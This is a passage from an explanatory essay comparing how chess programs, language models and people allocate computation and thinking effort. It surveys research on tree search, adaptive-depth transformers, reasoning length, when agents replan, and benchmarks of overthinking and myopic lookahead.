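It is less clear how much of this applies to chess. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), a commentary on the study, describes four-in-a-row as relatively simple. Its important patterns are easy to spot, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues expect that chess experts also learn patterns that beginners would not think to look for. Researchers estimated how much each source contributed to the 90 points in four-in-a-row, but they cannot do the same for a grandmaster's advantage because nobody has yet built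 a model of human planning in chess that works through a player's search step by step.

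## How machines divide up their computation

Researchers have to infer which moves a grandmaster considers, but programmers can count every position a chess program examines and trace why it examined each one. An AI system may be able to choose which move to search next, how much processing to give a single word, how much to write before answering, and when to make a new plan. Its designers make some of these choices, and the system learns others.

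### Tree search in game programs

For decades, the strongest chess programs searched enormous numbers of positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced a more selective program, AlphaZero, and tested it against the 2016 version of Stockfish. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, with scoring rules that experts had refined by hand. It examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined about 80,000. With a minute per move, AlphaZero did not lose any of 100 games. The programs ran on different hardware, so this was not a clean test of their search methods, but AlphaZero clearly didn't need as many positions to play at that level.

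AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network estimates how good a position is and gives each move a probability that reflects how promising it looks before any search. The program then runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows the tree move by move until it reaches a position the program hasn't examined. The program adds that position to the tree, uses the network to estimate its value, and updates the average value of every move along the path. After the last simulation, it typically plays the move it has tried most often.

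At each point in a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the scoring rule in a simple form:

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, and P is the probability the network gave it. n is the number of times the program has visited this move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position. The constant c sets how much weight the program gives to moves it has not yet examined much.

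Suppose c is 1 and N is 35. One move has a Q of 0.5, a P of 0.6 and 30 visits. Another has a Q of 0.4, a P of 0.3 and 5 visits. Their scores are

0.5 + 0.6 × √35 / 31 ≈ 0.61

0.4 + 0.3 × √35 / 6 ≈ 0.70

The program runs the next simulation on the second move. That move has a lower average and a lower initial rating, but the program has hardly examined it. If three more simulations leave its average at 0.4, its score drops to about 0.61, while the first move's score rises to about 0.62, and the program goes back to the first move. If the three simulations raise the second move's average, the program keeps examining it.

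The second term of the score works a little like a value of computation, because it is large for plausible moves that the program has explored little. But it doesn't account for whether another simulation could change the final choice, or how much computation that simulation would take. The rule also doesn't determine when to stop simulating. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) gave their program, MuZero, 800 simulations for every move in board games. A program that followed this scheme exactly would spend as much computation on a position with only one legal move as on the hardest position of the game.

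People designed this rule. In the version that Schrittwieser and colleagues used, c grows with the number of visits, but over 800 simulations it rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29. The program learns the probabilities and values that go into the formula through a great deal of practice. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate games against itself. AlphaZero also had the rules of the game, which it used to work out which moves were legal, where they led and when the game was over.

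MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves, although in board games it was given a list of the legal moves in the current position. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, after a million training steps, each on 2,048 examples. By comparison, the beginners in the study by Collins and colleagues started playing new board games after reading a page of rules.

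Training can also reduce the need for search. On Atari video games, MuZero played well with a single simulation per move, and more search stopped helping after about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the network had absorbed the benefits of searching. In Go, however, MuZero kept improving with searches a hundred times as long as those used in training.

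### Computation inside a transformer

Language models don't run a tree search like this unless someone adds one. Most are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In a standard transformer, every token goes through every layer.

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) uses the common rule of thumb that a network performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter, a number it learns in training. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token, whether it is completing an obvious phrase or producing the answer to a difficult sum. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, because there are more earlier tokens to take into account, but at a given length an easy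 token takes nearly as much computation as a hard one.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token, so different tokens can use different parameters. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the router always picks the same number of experts, every token still gets the same amount of expert computation.

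In 2016, Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time, in which a network can repeat a step and learns when to stop. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, describe a common modern version. After each pass, a small component called a gate estimates the probability of stopping at that point, and the network stops once the accumulated probability reaches a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first pass and 0.5 after the second, the total is

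0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

With a threshold of 0.5, the network stops after two passes.

In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) let tokens skip layers instead. At some layers, a router scores all the tokens in a passage, and only the highest-scoring ones go through the layer. The rest pass by unchanged. In the best version, every second layer processed just 12.5% of the tokens. Some of these models performed as well as standard ones trained with the same amount of computation, and were over 50% faster when generating text. A model generating text can't compare a token with later ones that don't exist yet, so Raposo and colleagues trained the model to predict which tokens would be selected, which it soon did with 99% accuracy.

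In this design, the network learns where to use its computation, but people set the total beforehand. The same is largely true of LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters that the Chinese company Meituan released in 2025. Some of its experts return the token unchanged. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the model uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters for a token, so the most demanding tokens get about 1.7 times as much computation as the least demanding. The model tended to use these experts too little, presumably because training did not penalize extra computation, so the developers added a controller that holds the average at about 27 billion parameters per token.

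Looped transformers can vary computation more widely by running the same layers several times, though not all of them do. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes several designs from 2025 and 2026, including Mixture-of-Recursions, which gives different tokens different numbers of passes, and Nanbeige 4.2, which sends every token through the same 22 layers twice.

Giving every token the same number of passes through a model wastes computation. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of a small model trained on the same data. In one version that always made two passes, the second pass improved the prediction for only about a quarter of tokens. It barely changed the prediction for 52.3% and made it worse for 21.7%.

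You and colleagues then trained a version that decides after each pass whether to make another. During training, they measured how much the next pass reduced the model's prediction error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. If another pass raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the error falls from 0.69 to 0.22, a gain of 0.47. A small added network learned to predict which tokens would gain enough to justify another pass. Its prediction is close to a learned value of computation for a single token.

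Across ten tests, the adaptive model averaged 40.6%, compared with 37.7% for the standard model, and used 1.21 times as much computation per token. A version that gave every token two passes scored lower than the adaptive model, at 39.4%, despite using almost twice as much computation as the standard model. When allowed up to eight passes, the adaptive model reached 42.5% with 2.37 times the standard model's computation. But the earlier looped designs in the same comparison, including one with a learned gate, did worse on competition mathematics than the standard model at equal computation.

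Learning when to stop is still difficult. Popescu and colleagues found that a simple rule, such as stopping once the model is confident enough in its prediction, often did at least as well as a learned gate. They suspect that the gate interferes with training because it also affects how much each pass contributes to what the network learns. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that gates can collapse early in training. With adjustments to prevent this, its looped model nearly matched an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters on mathematics and reading, using equal computation. It did worse on knowledge and common sense, which may be because repeating layers adds processing but no room to store facts.

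It is uncertain whether the strongest current models use loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a report in The Information that OpenAI built its Astra model as a looped transformer. Shortly after GPT-6 Astra's release, Raschka still described accounts of its architecture as rumours.

### Chains of thought

A standard transformer can still spend more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens. A model with 40 layers runs them in sequence once for each token. The last layer's output can reach the first layer only as a written token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. After 500 tokens of reasoning, the answer can depend on up to 500 × 40 = 20,000 layers run in sequence.

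To multiply 47 by 86, for example, a model can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and that 47 × 6 is 282, and then add them to get 4,042. Each step is a small problem, and the text holds the results until the model needs them. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) attribute the benefits of a chain of thought to the extra depth of computation and to tokens that hold intermediate results. They also cite a review of more than 100 papers, which found that writing out steps helps mainly with mathematics and logic. Researchers have questioned whether models always rely on the reasoning they write.

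The model ends its reasoning by writing a marker, which it predicts like any other token. Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. If attempts in which the model backtracks after an error succeed more often, it learns to backtrack more. It learns when to stop in the same way. But if the reward depends only on the answer, training favors a slightly more reliable chain of reasoning even when it is much longer. De Sabbata and colleagues say that such training tends to lengthen reasoning on all questions, regardless of difficulty.

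*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* criticises current reasoning systems for starting to answer without first judging how hard the task is or which approach suits it. It proposes a separate monitoring stage but does not test a system with one. A separate stage may not be necessary, since a model can assess the problem at the start of its chain of thought if training rewards this.

Users and developers can also control how much a model reasons. Many current models have effort settings, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, let users set a budget for its reasoning. Developers can train a model to reason at greater or lesser length depending on the setting, or have the surrounding software stop the reasoning at a limit. Either way, a person chooses the level before the model starts on the problem, and the model can adjust only within that level.

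With automatic routing, the user doesn't have to choose. A router estimates how difficult a request is and sends easy ones to a small model and hard ones to a larger one. De Sabbata and colleagues note that this requires several models as well as the router. The router also has to estimate difficulty from the request alone, whereas a chess player may discover only after a minute's thought that a position needs ten.

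### Rewarding answers minus the cost of thinking

De Sabbata and colleagues tried to teach a single model to make this judgement itself. They based its training reward on the value of computation:

R = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − γ × length(z)

Here x is the question, y the correct answer and z the chain of thought. The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability of the correct answer, and γ is the penalty for each token.

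Suppose each token reduces the reward by 0.01, and the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 10% without reasoning. A chain of 50 tokens that raises this to 80% receives a reward of 2.08 − 0.5 = 1.58. A chain of 150 tokens that raises it to 90% receives only 2.20 − 1.5 = 0.70. On an easy question, where the model starts at 90%, a chain of 50 tokens that raises the probability to 95% receives 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45, so the model would do better to answer immediately.

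The researchers used two versions of Meta's Llama, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and 4,096 questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. In each round, the model wrote four chains of reasoning per question. The researchers kept those that scored above the average for their question and trained the model to imitate them. They compared this method, called RaM, with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on any chain that leads to the right answer.

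The smaller model was 50.1% accurate with RaM and 47.4% with STaR, and it used 23% fewer tokens on average with RaM (171 instead of 223). The larger model was 63.5% accurate with RaM and 61.9% with STaR, and it used 32% fewer tokens with RaM (146 instead of 215).

A model can write less without adapting to difficulty, so De Sabbata and colleagues also separated the questions each model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. The table includes the versions of Llama that Meta trained to follow instructions.

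| Model | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smaller Llama, STaR | 195 | 128 | 34.4% |
| Smaller Llama, RaM | 145 | 72 | 50.3% |
| Smaller Llama, Meta's version | 222 | 221 | 0.5% |
| Larger Llama, STaR | 202 | 129.5 | 35.9% |
| Larger Llama, RaM | 139 | 89 | 36.0% |
| Larger Llama, Meta's version | 228 | 226 | 0.9% |

Meta's versions hardly adapted. RaM made the smaller model much more adaptive than STaR did, but it shortened the larger model's chains by about the same proportion on easy and hard questions. So the evidence that this reward teaches a model to judge difficulty, and not just to be brief, comes mostly from the smaller model. RaM also saved tokens on a test with unfamiliar questions. The smaller model's accuracy rose slightly and the larger one's fell from 40.2% to 36.4%, though the margins of error overlap.

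The training reward depends on the correct answer, which a model doesn't have when someone asks it a new question. The trained model relies on what it learned from examples about how much reasoning a kind of question usually needs, and does not calculate the value of another token.

### Learning when to plan

A single question needs one decision about how long to think, but an agent acting over hundreds of steps can reconsider its plan at each one. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. At each step, the agent received a description of its surroundings and replied with an action, sometimes after writing a plan.

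One account applies the value of computation to making a new plan. The drawbacks of replanning include the tokens and time it uses, as well as instability, since an agent that keeps changing its plan may go back and forth without finishing anything.

The researchers first tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no training on the game. It did best when it planned every four steps. Planning at every step was little better than never planning, and used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps. In a second game, where agents had to find a route through a network they could only partly see, those that planned at every step turned back most often. But the best frequency varied. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse at finding routes the more often it planned, possibly because the task was too easy for it to need plans.

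When told to plan only if necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It learned first from 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals, and then from its own play through reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained some models with reinforcement learning alone and others to act without plans.

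| Agent | When it plans | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 70 billion parameters, no training on the game | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8 billion, examples and reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

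The fully trained small model did about as well as the best version of the large one while writing 85% fewer tokens. Only the small model had practised the game, so this does not show that it was better at planning in general. The comparison among the small models is more informative. The freedom to plan raised the score from 0.298 to 0.387 when the models had examples to learn from, but lowered it when they had none. Reinforcement learning apparently needed some reasonable planning to build on.

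The trained agent also planned less often as it gained experience, and its plans became shorter. When the researchers penalized it for the tokens in its plans, it planned even less but scored about the same. They suggest that it had absorbed some of the planning into its ordinary choice of actions, as MuZero seems to have done with search.

The agent's judgement was still far from perfect. Another language model, evaluating the plans, found that the agent completed 20% of them within 15 steps and had good reason to replace another 41%. The agent neither completed the remaining 39% in that time nor had a clear reason to abandon them.

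### Sub-goals, notes and delegation

The plans in Crafter were mostly sub-goals written in ordinary language. To produce varied examples, Paglieri and colleagues used 16 different instructions, such as to give the next sub-goal, name the most important milestone, or say whether the agent needed more information before continuing. In one game, the trained agent was low on food and stopped what it was doing to look for some. In another, it made a sensible plan to craft an item but failed because it hadn't checked that the furnace it needed was within reach.

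The agent could also carry out better plans than the ones it made. When people wrote plans for it, it finished the game by collecting diamonds, which it had never done by itself. This took about 20 attempts. Its own choice of sub-goals had therefore partly limited its performance.

The harness does most of the work of storing sub-goals. In Crafter, it kept the current plan, deleted the previous one, and showed the model at most its 16 most recent observations. The agent lost anything it had seen earlier unless the plan mentioned it, so the plan also served as a note. Other harnesses let a model save files and read them later, or have it summarise older steps to make room for new ones. Such a system still has to decide what to write down and when to reread it.

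An agent can also delegate a sub-goal. It writes a description of the task, and the harness passes it to another copy of the model or to a different model, which works separately and returns a result. The first agent doesn't have to read all the intermediate steps, and several agents can work at the same time. But an agent that receives a poor description may solve the wrong problem. The first agent also has to judge whether each sub-goal is worth the computation and whether to trust the result.

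### What architecture, training and the harness each contribute

The architecture of a language model sets the minimum and maximum computation for one token. In a standard transformer, these are nearly the same at a given length of text, while in an adaptive design the network can vary its computation between them. A model can learn in training how many tokens to write for a problem, since the architecture does not determine this. It can also learn when to backtrack, which sub-goal to pursue and when to make a new plan. The harness, the software around the model, can limit the number of tokens, store plans, select what the model sees, and call other models.

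The results in Crafter help separate these contributions. Changing only the instructions about when to plan raised the large model's score from 0.343 to 0.379. Adding examples before reinforcement learning raised the small model's score from 0.210 to 0.387 without changing its basic architecture. As with the different harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, the lower scores alone would not have shown a limit in the architecture.

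The boundaries are less clear in AlphaZero. Its search rule is software around a neural network, so it looks like a harness, but the network learned to play by imitating the results of that search. The ability to divide up effort is part of the architecture if we count the whole program as the system, but it is something people supplied if we count only the network. The same question arises for a language model trained inside a particular harness.

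## Whether language models spend thought where it helps

A model that has learned to write more about some problems than others may still use its tokens where they don't help. Researchers have studied this mostly by comparing the length of a model's chain of thought with the time people take on the same problem. If the two agree, the model writes more about problems that people find hard, but some of those are so hard that more thought is useless. People also set a modest standard, since the chess players whom Russek and colleagues studied matched their thinking time only loosely to the benefit of thinking.

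Most of this research used models from 2025 whose reasoning anyone can read. None of it tested models released after mid-2026, so it gives no direct evidence about later ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Problems that take both people and models longer

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements about whether statements are consistent, questions about relations between several things, intuitive questions about causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, the puzzle doesn't change while the solver works on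 it.

The researchers timed people's responses and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought. They didn't time the models because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the effort a problem takes. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC puzzles took the most.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports its main correlations for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The correlation between the number of tokens the model used and people's response times averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind, and was 0.97 between the averages for the seven kinds. The 0.97 is weaker evidence that the model responds to difficulty, because it rests on only seven points and because a page of grids takes people longer to read than a sum and takes a model more tokens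 to describe. The 0.57 is better evidence, though it accounts for only about a third of the variation.

Critics replied that similar timing does not imply similar thinking, and that long chains of thought may reflect a habit of writing at length. Vankov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, wrote long traces even for trivial sums such as 2 + 2. To test this objection, Hu and Wang compared easier and harder versions of the same arithmetic problems, such as sums without and with carrying, using GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the numbers were written in digits but not in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern. A habit of writing at length would not explain these differences.

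Hu and Wang also cite evidence that the match depends on how a model learned to reason. When developers trained smaller models to imitate the traces of a reasoning model, the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The smaller models had learned the style of long reasoning better than they had learned when to use it. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found a similar match in three reasoning models on problems that require finding a likely explanation and whose form does not reveal their difficulty. The models and people also tended to make similar errors.

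### Changing method as a problem grows

Allocating effort well means working harder on hard problems, but also switching to a more efficient method when the usual one becomes too laborious. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested whether language models make this switch, using the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking and two related models not specialised for reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next Instruct.

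Each problem listed 3 to 16 on/off variables and a series of trials with their outcomes. Two of the variables determined the outcome by a known logical rule, and the model had to find them. It could check each pair in turn against the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that didn't fit.

Three variables form only 3 pairs, which are easy to check one by one, but 16 variables form 120. Suppose the rule is that both variables in the correct pair must be on, and a trial with 8 variables on has a positive outcome. The correct pair must be among those 8, which leaves 28 pairs, and the solver can forget the other 8 variables. If the rule is instead that exactly one of the two must be on, the same trial leaves 64 pairs involving all 16 variables, so the solver has to keep track of much more to eliminate pairs.

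The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. For "exactly one" rules, the DeepSeek models shifted less and the Qwen models hardly shifted at all. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can adapt to how much work a method takes even if nothing in their training rewards using less effort.

The change of method is better evidence for this than the length of the traces. Traces became longer with more variables and trials, but a program that followed one fixed procedure would also do more work on those problems. The change of method was far from consistent, since a statistical model based on the number of pairs and trials explained only a small part of it. The researchers did not give the problems to people, so the study doesn't show whether people would switch at the same point.

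### When an attempt is failing

People and models may find the same problems hard but give up at different points. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) looked for this difference in data released by de Varda and colleagues. The analysis covered DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air and the two GPT-OSS models.

On ARC puzzles, the models again wrote more about puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were weak, at 0.16 to 0.30. But on the same puzzle, people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, whereas models wrote about 26% more in failed attempts than in successful ones. The models' failed attempts also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful attempts of the same length.

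Some people apparently stop early when they see no way forward. Records of how people edited the grids support this up to a point. Among failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits, but the slowest quarter had a median of 79, so other people worked hard and still failed. The intuitive questions showed the same contrast between people and models. The questions about relations did not show it clearly, though each model got only five to eight of those wrong.

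Long failed attempts don't necessarily mean that the models wasted effort. Nobody knows beforehand that an attempt will fail, and persisting for a long time produces some long failures even if it also produces more successes. A person who gives up early may do so out of boredom rather than good judgment. Each model also tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and models that didn't. Wang proposes randomly assigning the same model different token limits on the same problem. If accuracy stopped rising while the traces kept getting longer, the extra text would be waste.

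### Judging unfamiliar games

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how models spend effort on something new, using the 121 variations on tic-tac-toe that beginners judged and played. They asked models to estimate each game's expected payoff and how much fun it would be, 20 times per game, and counted the reasoning tokens that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5 used.

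The number of tokens the models used varied widely and was hard to explain. Games that differed from tic-tac-toe in more ways did not take measurably more tokens. The models usually used far fewer tokens to judge fun than to estimate payoff, although fun is the vaguer question and may involve several others, such as whether the game is fair and how long it lasts. When estimating payoff, the models other than DeepSeek-R1 tended to some extent to use more tokens on the same games, but this hardly happened when they judged fun. Token use was also not strongly related to how close the models came to the correct payoff or to people's answers.

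Part of this unpredictability may come from the measure of novelty, which counts changes to the rules and the board. A game with several changes can be easy to judge if the first player obviously wins. The study also did not compare how many tokens the models used with how long people thought about the same games, so people's effort might be unpredictable too.

The models gave good answers even though they allocated their reasoning erratically. On the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, GPT-5's estimates matched that result with an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for people's estimates. The models may also have reached their answers differently from people. People seem to simulate a few games, while DeepSeek-R1 more often compared a game with familiar ones or tried to calculate the payoff.

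### Six problems and one budget

Overthinking means continuing to work on a problem when more effort would not help or would do more good elsewhere. Underthinking means stopping, or dropping a promising line of thought, when a little more effort would probably have helped. To recognise either, a researcher needs some idea of what else the model could have done with the effort.

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark, measures this by giving a model six problems and a single budget for all of them. Each set has three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, and the model is not told how hard each one is. In one version, the model writes a single response within a token limit. In the other, it can run commands and code, with a limit on the number of actions. The limit is either 20% or 80% of the model's average use without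 a limit, so a model that averages 10,000 tokens gets 2,000 or 8,000.

The main comparison covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, Hy-3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last two ran with reasoning turned off because their developers do not reveal the models' reasoning.

One run by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Chat, is a clear case of overthinking in this broad sense. The model had ten actions for six programming problems and used all ten on one of them, writing, repairing and testing a program that was still wrong at the end. It never started the other five. When it worked on problems separately, it had solved four of those five with two actions each, so it could have earned four points with eight actions instead of none with ten.

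A run by DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended in underthinking. One task was to build a palindrome from 68 letters. The model used only 65 and noted the fault. It first had to move on, because the software required it to try every problem once before returning to any. Later it was free to return and had one action left, but it kept the incomplete answer.

To measure such losses more generally, the researchers ran each model on each problem separately, with different budgets. They calculated which division of the shared budget would have earned the most points. This ideal division did better than the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and equalled it in the other. Without tools, the average difference was 1.16 correct answers out of six.

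The ideal division is a demanding standard because it depends on knowing afterwards how much effort each problem needed. People would fall short of it too, though nobody has measured by how much. The ideal division also relies on success rates from only five runs at each budget, so it sometimes favours a problem the model solved by luck.

Equal allocation gives each problem a sixth of the budget, so it needs no such foresight. Without tools and with the 80% limit, it earned more points than the model's own allocation for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, and for four according to its results section. But the calculation favors equal allocation, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the model's recorded successes would have fitted into a sixth of the budget, while the model's own score is an average over its runs. An equal split is also not always sensible,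 since with the 20% limit it would have given GPT-5.5 six tokens for each abstract reasoning problem.

A simpler result does not depend on either standard. The researchers put the problems in random order, so the first should deserve no more effort than the last. But without tools and with the 20% limit, models spent between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, when an equal share would have been 16.7%. At both limits, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first. Many models evidently worked through the problems in order and ran short of output for the later ones.

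Tools and a running count of the remaining actions gave the models more chances to adjust. Ten annotators read the records of all the runs and marked each substantive change of strategy that followed new evidence, such as a failed test. With tools, four of the models made such a change in 38.5% to 63.4% of their runs, while Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 made none. The annotators called a change sensible if it took account of progress, cost, the chance of success or the remaining budget. Across runs with and without tools, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a sensible change more than half the time.

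These rates probably understate how often models adjust. The annotators needed an exact quotation as evidence, so they did not count unexplained changes of course. The two models without a reasoning mode also produced less visible text to quote. A run that starts with a good plan needs no change, so there is no natural reason to treat half as a target.

Wang and colleagues also tested a rule in the harness that gives every problem one action before any gets a second. With this rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average programming score under the 20% limit rose from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six. GLM-5.2 and Hy-3 also improved on programming, but Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48 on abstract reasoning. The researchers suggest that the rule helps with programming because an error message or a test shows which problems deserve more effort, while a quick look at a puzzle often reveals little. The three models did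 better at programming with the same network and the same budget, so at least some of their wasted effort there came from how they chose to proceed.

### Looking ahead without using it

All these studies measure how much effort goes into a problem. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what that effort consists of, using four-in-a-row on the same 4-by-9 board as the research on human players. The researchers ran a tournament of 1,404 games in which each of 27 models played every other model four times. Full reasoning was available for 14 of the models, which gave the researchers 9,696 traces from versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS-120B.

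GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. If a model considered a move and two possible replies to it, the tree had one branch that split in two. GPT-5 and a human reader agreed on the tree's greatest depth for 98.6% of the 140 traces checked.

The models' average maximum search depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, while estimates for people in the same game are four to six. Models with larger search trees won more often, and GPT-OSS-120B both searched more and won more at its high effort setting than at its medium one, so the extra thinking was useful. The benefit seemed to come from breadth, since among models that considered the same number of first moves, those that looked further ahead did not win more.

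Chen and colleagues then tested which parts of a tree predicted the model's move. They scored positions by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in a row, much as in the research on people. Suppose a model considers moves A and B. The position scores 5 after A and 3 after B, but the opponent's best reply would reduce these scores to 1 and 2. A player who uses the whole tree chooses B, while a myopic player, who scores only the position right after each move, chooses A.

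The myopic rule predicted moves better for all 13 models with enough data. When only one of the two rules predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. A third rule allowed for something in between. It gave a position the value

V = (1 − γ) × h + γ × V′

where h is the score of the position itself, V′ is the value after the best reply, and γ is the weight on what comes later. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general way of scoring positions, it was zero for ten models, 0.21 and 0.23 for two, and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Even at 0.44, A would be worth 3.24 and B only 2.56, so the player would still choose A. For a few models, then, "ignores deeper moves" is too strong, but the later moves had less influence than the position right after the first one.

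A correlation between traces and moves can't show that the text influenced the choice, so the researchers removed parts of three models' traces and had each model choose again without further reasoning. Removing only the paragraphs that stated the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows what happened when they also removed everything about one candidate move and then put some of it back.

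| What the researchers did, besides removing the final decision | Moves that changed, for the chosen move's branch | Moves that changed, for the largest rejected branch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Put back paragraphs about the first move only | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Put back deeper paragraphs as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

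The model's written reasoning affected its choice, since removing the chosen branch often changed the move. Restoring only the text about the first move was nearly enough to bring back the original choice, and the paragraphs about later moves added little.

However, the restored paragraphs in this experiment could include a verdict that the model wrote after looking ahead, such as that a move looks strong. If the deeper analysis shaped that verdict, its influence would remain after the analysis was removed. The results show that a model doesn't need to see the deeper text when choosing again, but they are weaker evidence that the deeper analysis had no effect when the model first wrote it.

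### How well the comparison with people holds up

The depth estimates for people and models come from different methods. Chen and colleagues read the models' trees from what the models wrote, while van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's trees from their moves. The human estimates may be too high, and the difference in depth might shrink if researchers had people think aloud and counted only the moves they named. A model may also consider positions inside the network without writing them down. Using the same method for both would be fairer, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in methods calls for caution.

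The people had also played many games of four-in-a-row, while the models received the rules in a prompt. The researchers picked the game partly because models had probably seen little of it in training. Human beginners at such games also seem to rely on quick, shallow evaluation, so this tendency makes the models similar to beginners more than it makes them different from people in general.

The contrast between broad search in models and deep search in people is also less sharp than Chen and colleagues suggest. In the human experiment, people improved more by paying better attention than by planning more deeply. A person who overlooks fewer patterns and a model that considers more first moves both do better because they miss fewer good options.

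Chen and colleagues could analyse only models with readable reasoning traces. GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 all played in the tournament, but their developers provide only summaries of their reasoning, which leave out steps. These models might use the results of looking further ahead, but the researchers could not determine whether they do.

Relying on shallow evaluation may be sensible. A model has to keep track of the board as it looks ahead, and mistakes accumulate. If it tracks each ply correctly 90% of the time, it will have the right position only 59% of the time after five plies. A model could play worse by relying on such error-prone lookahead, much as people in the treasure game had less reason to plan when the outcome was random. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. One test would be whether models that track later positions more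 accurately also give them more weight.

Unreliable foresight would explain why a model doesn't use its deeper analysis, but not why it writes that analysis. Chen and colleagues suspect that models, unlike people, have too little incentive to avoid useless thinking. Training that penalises length, such as De Sabbata and colleagues' method, would provide that incentive.

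## How people and AI compare in unfamiliar games

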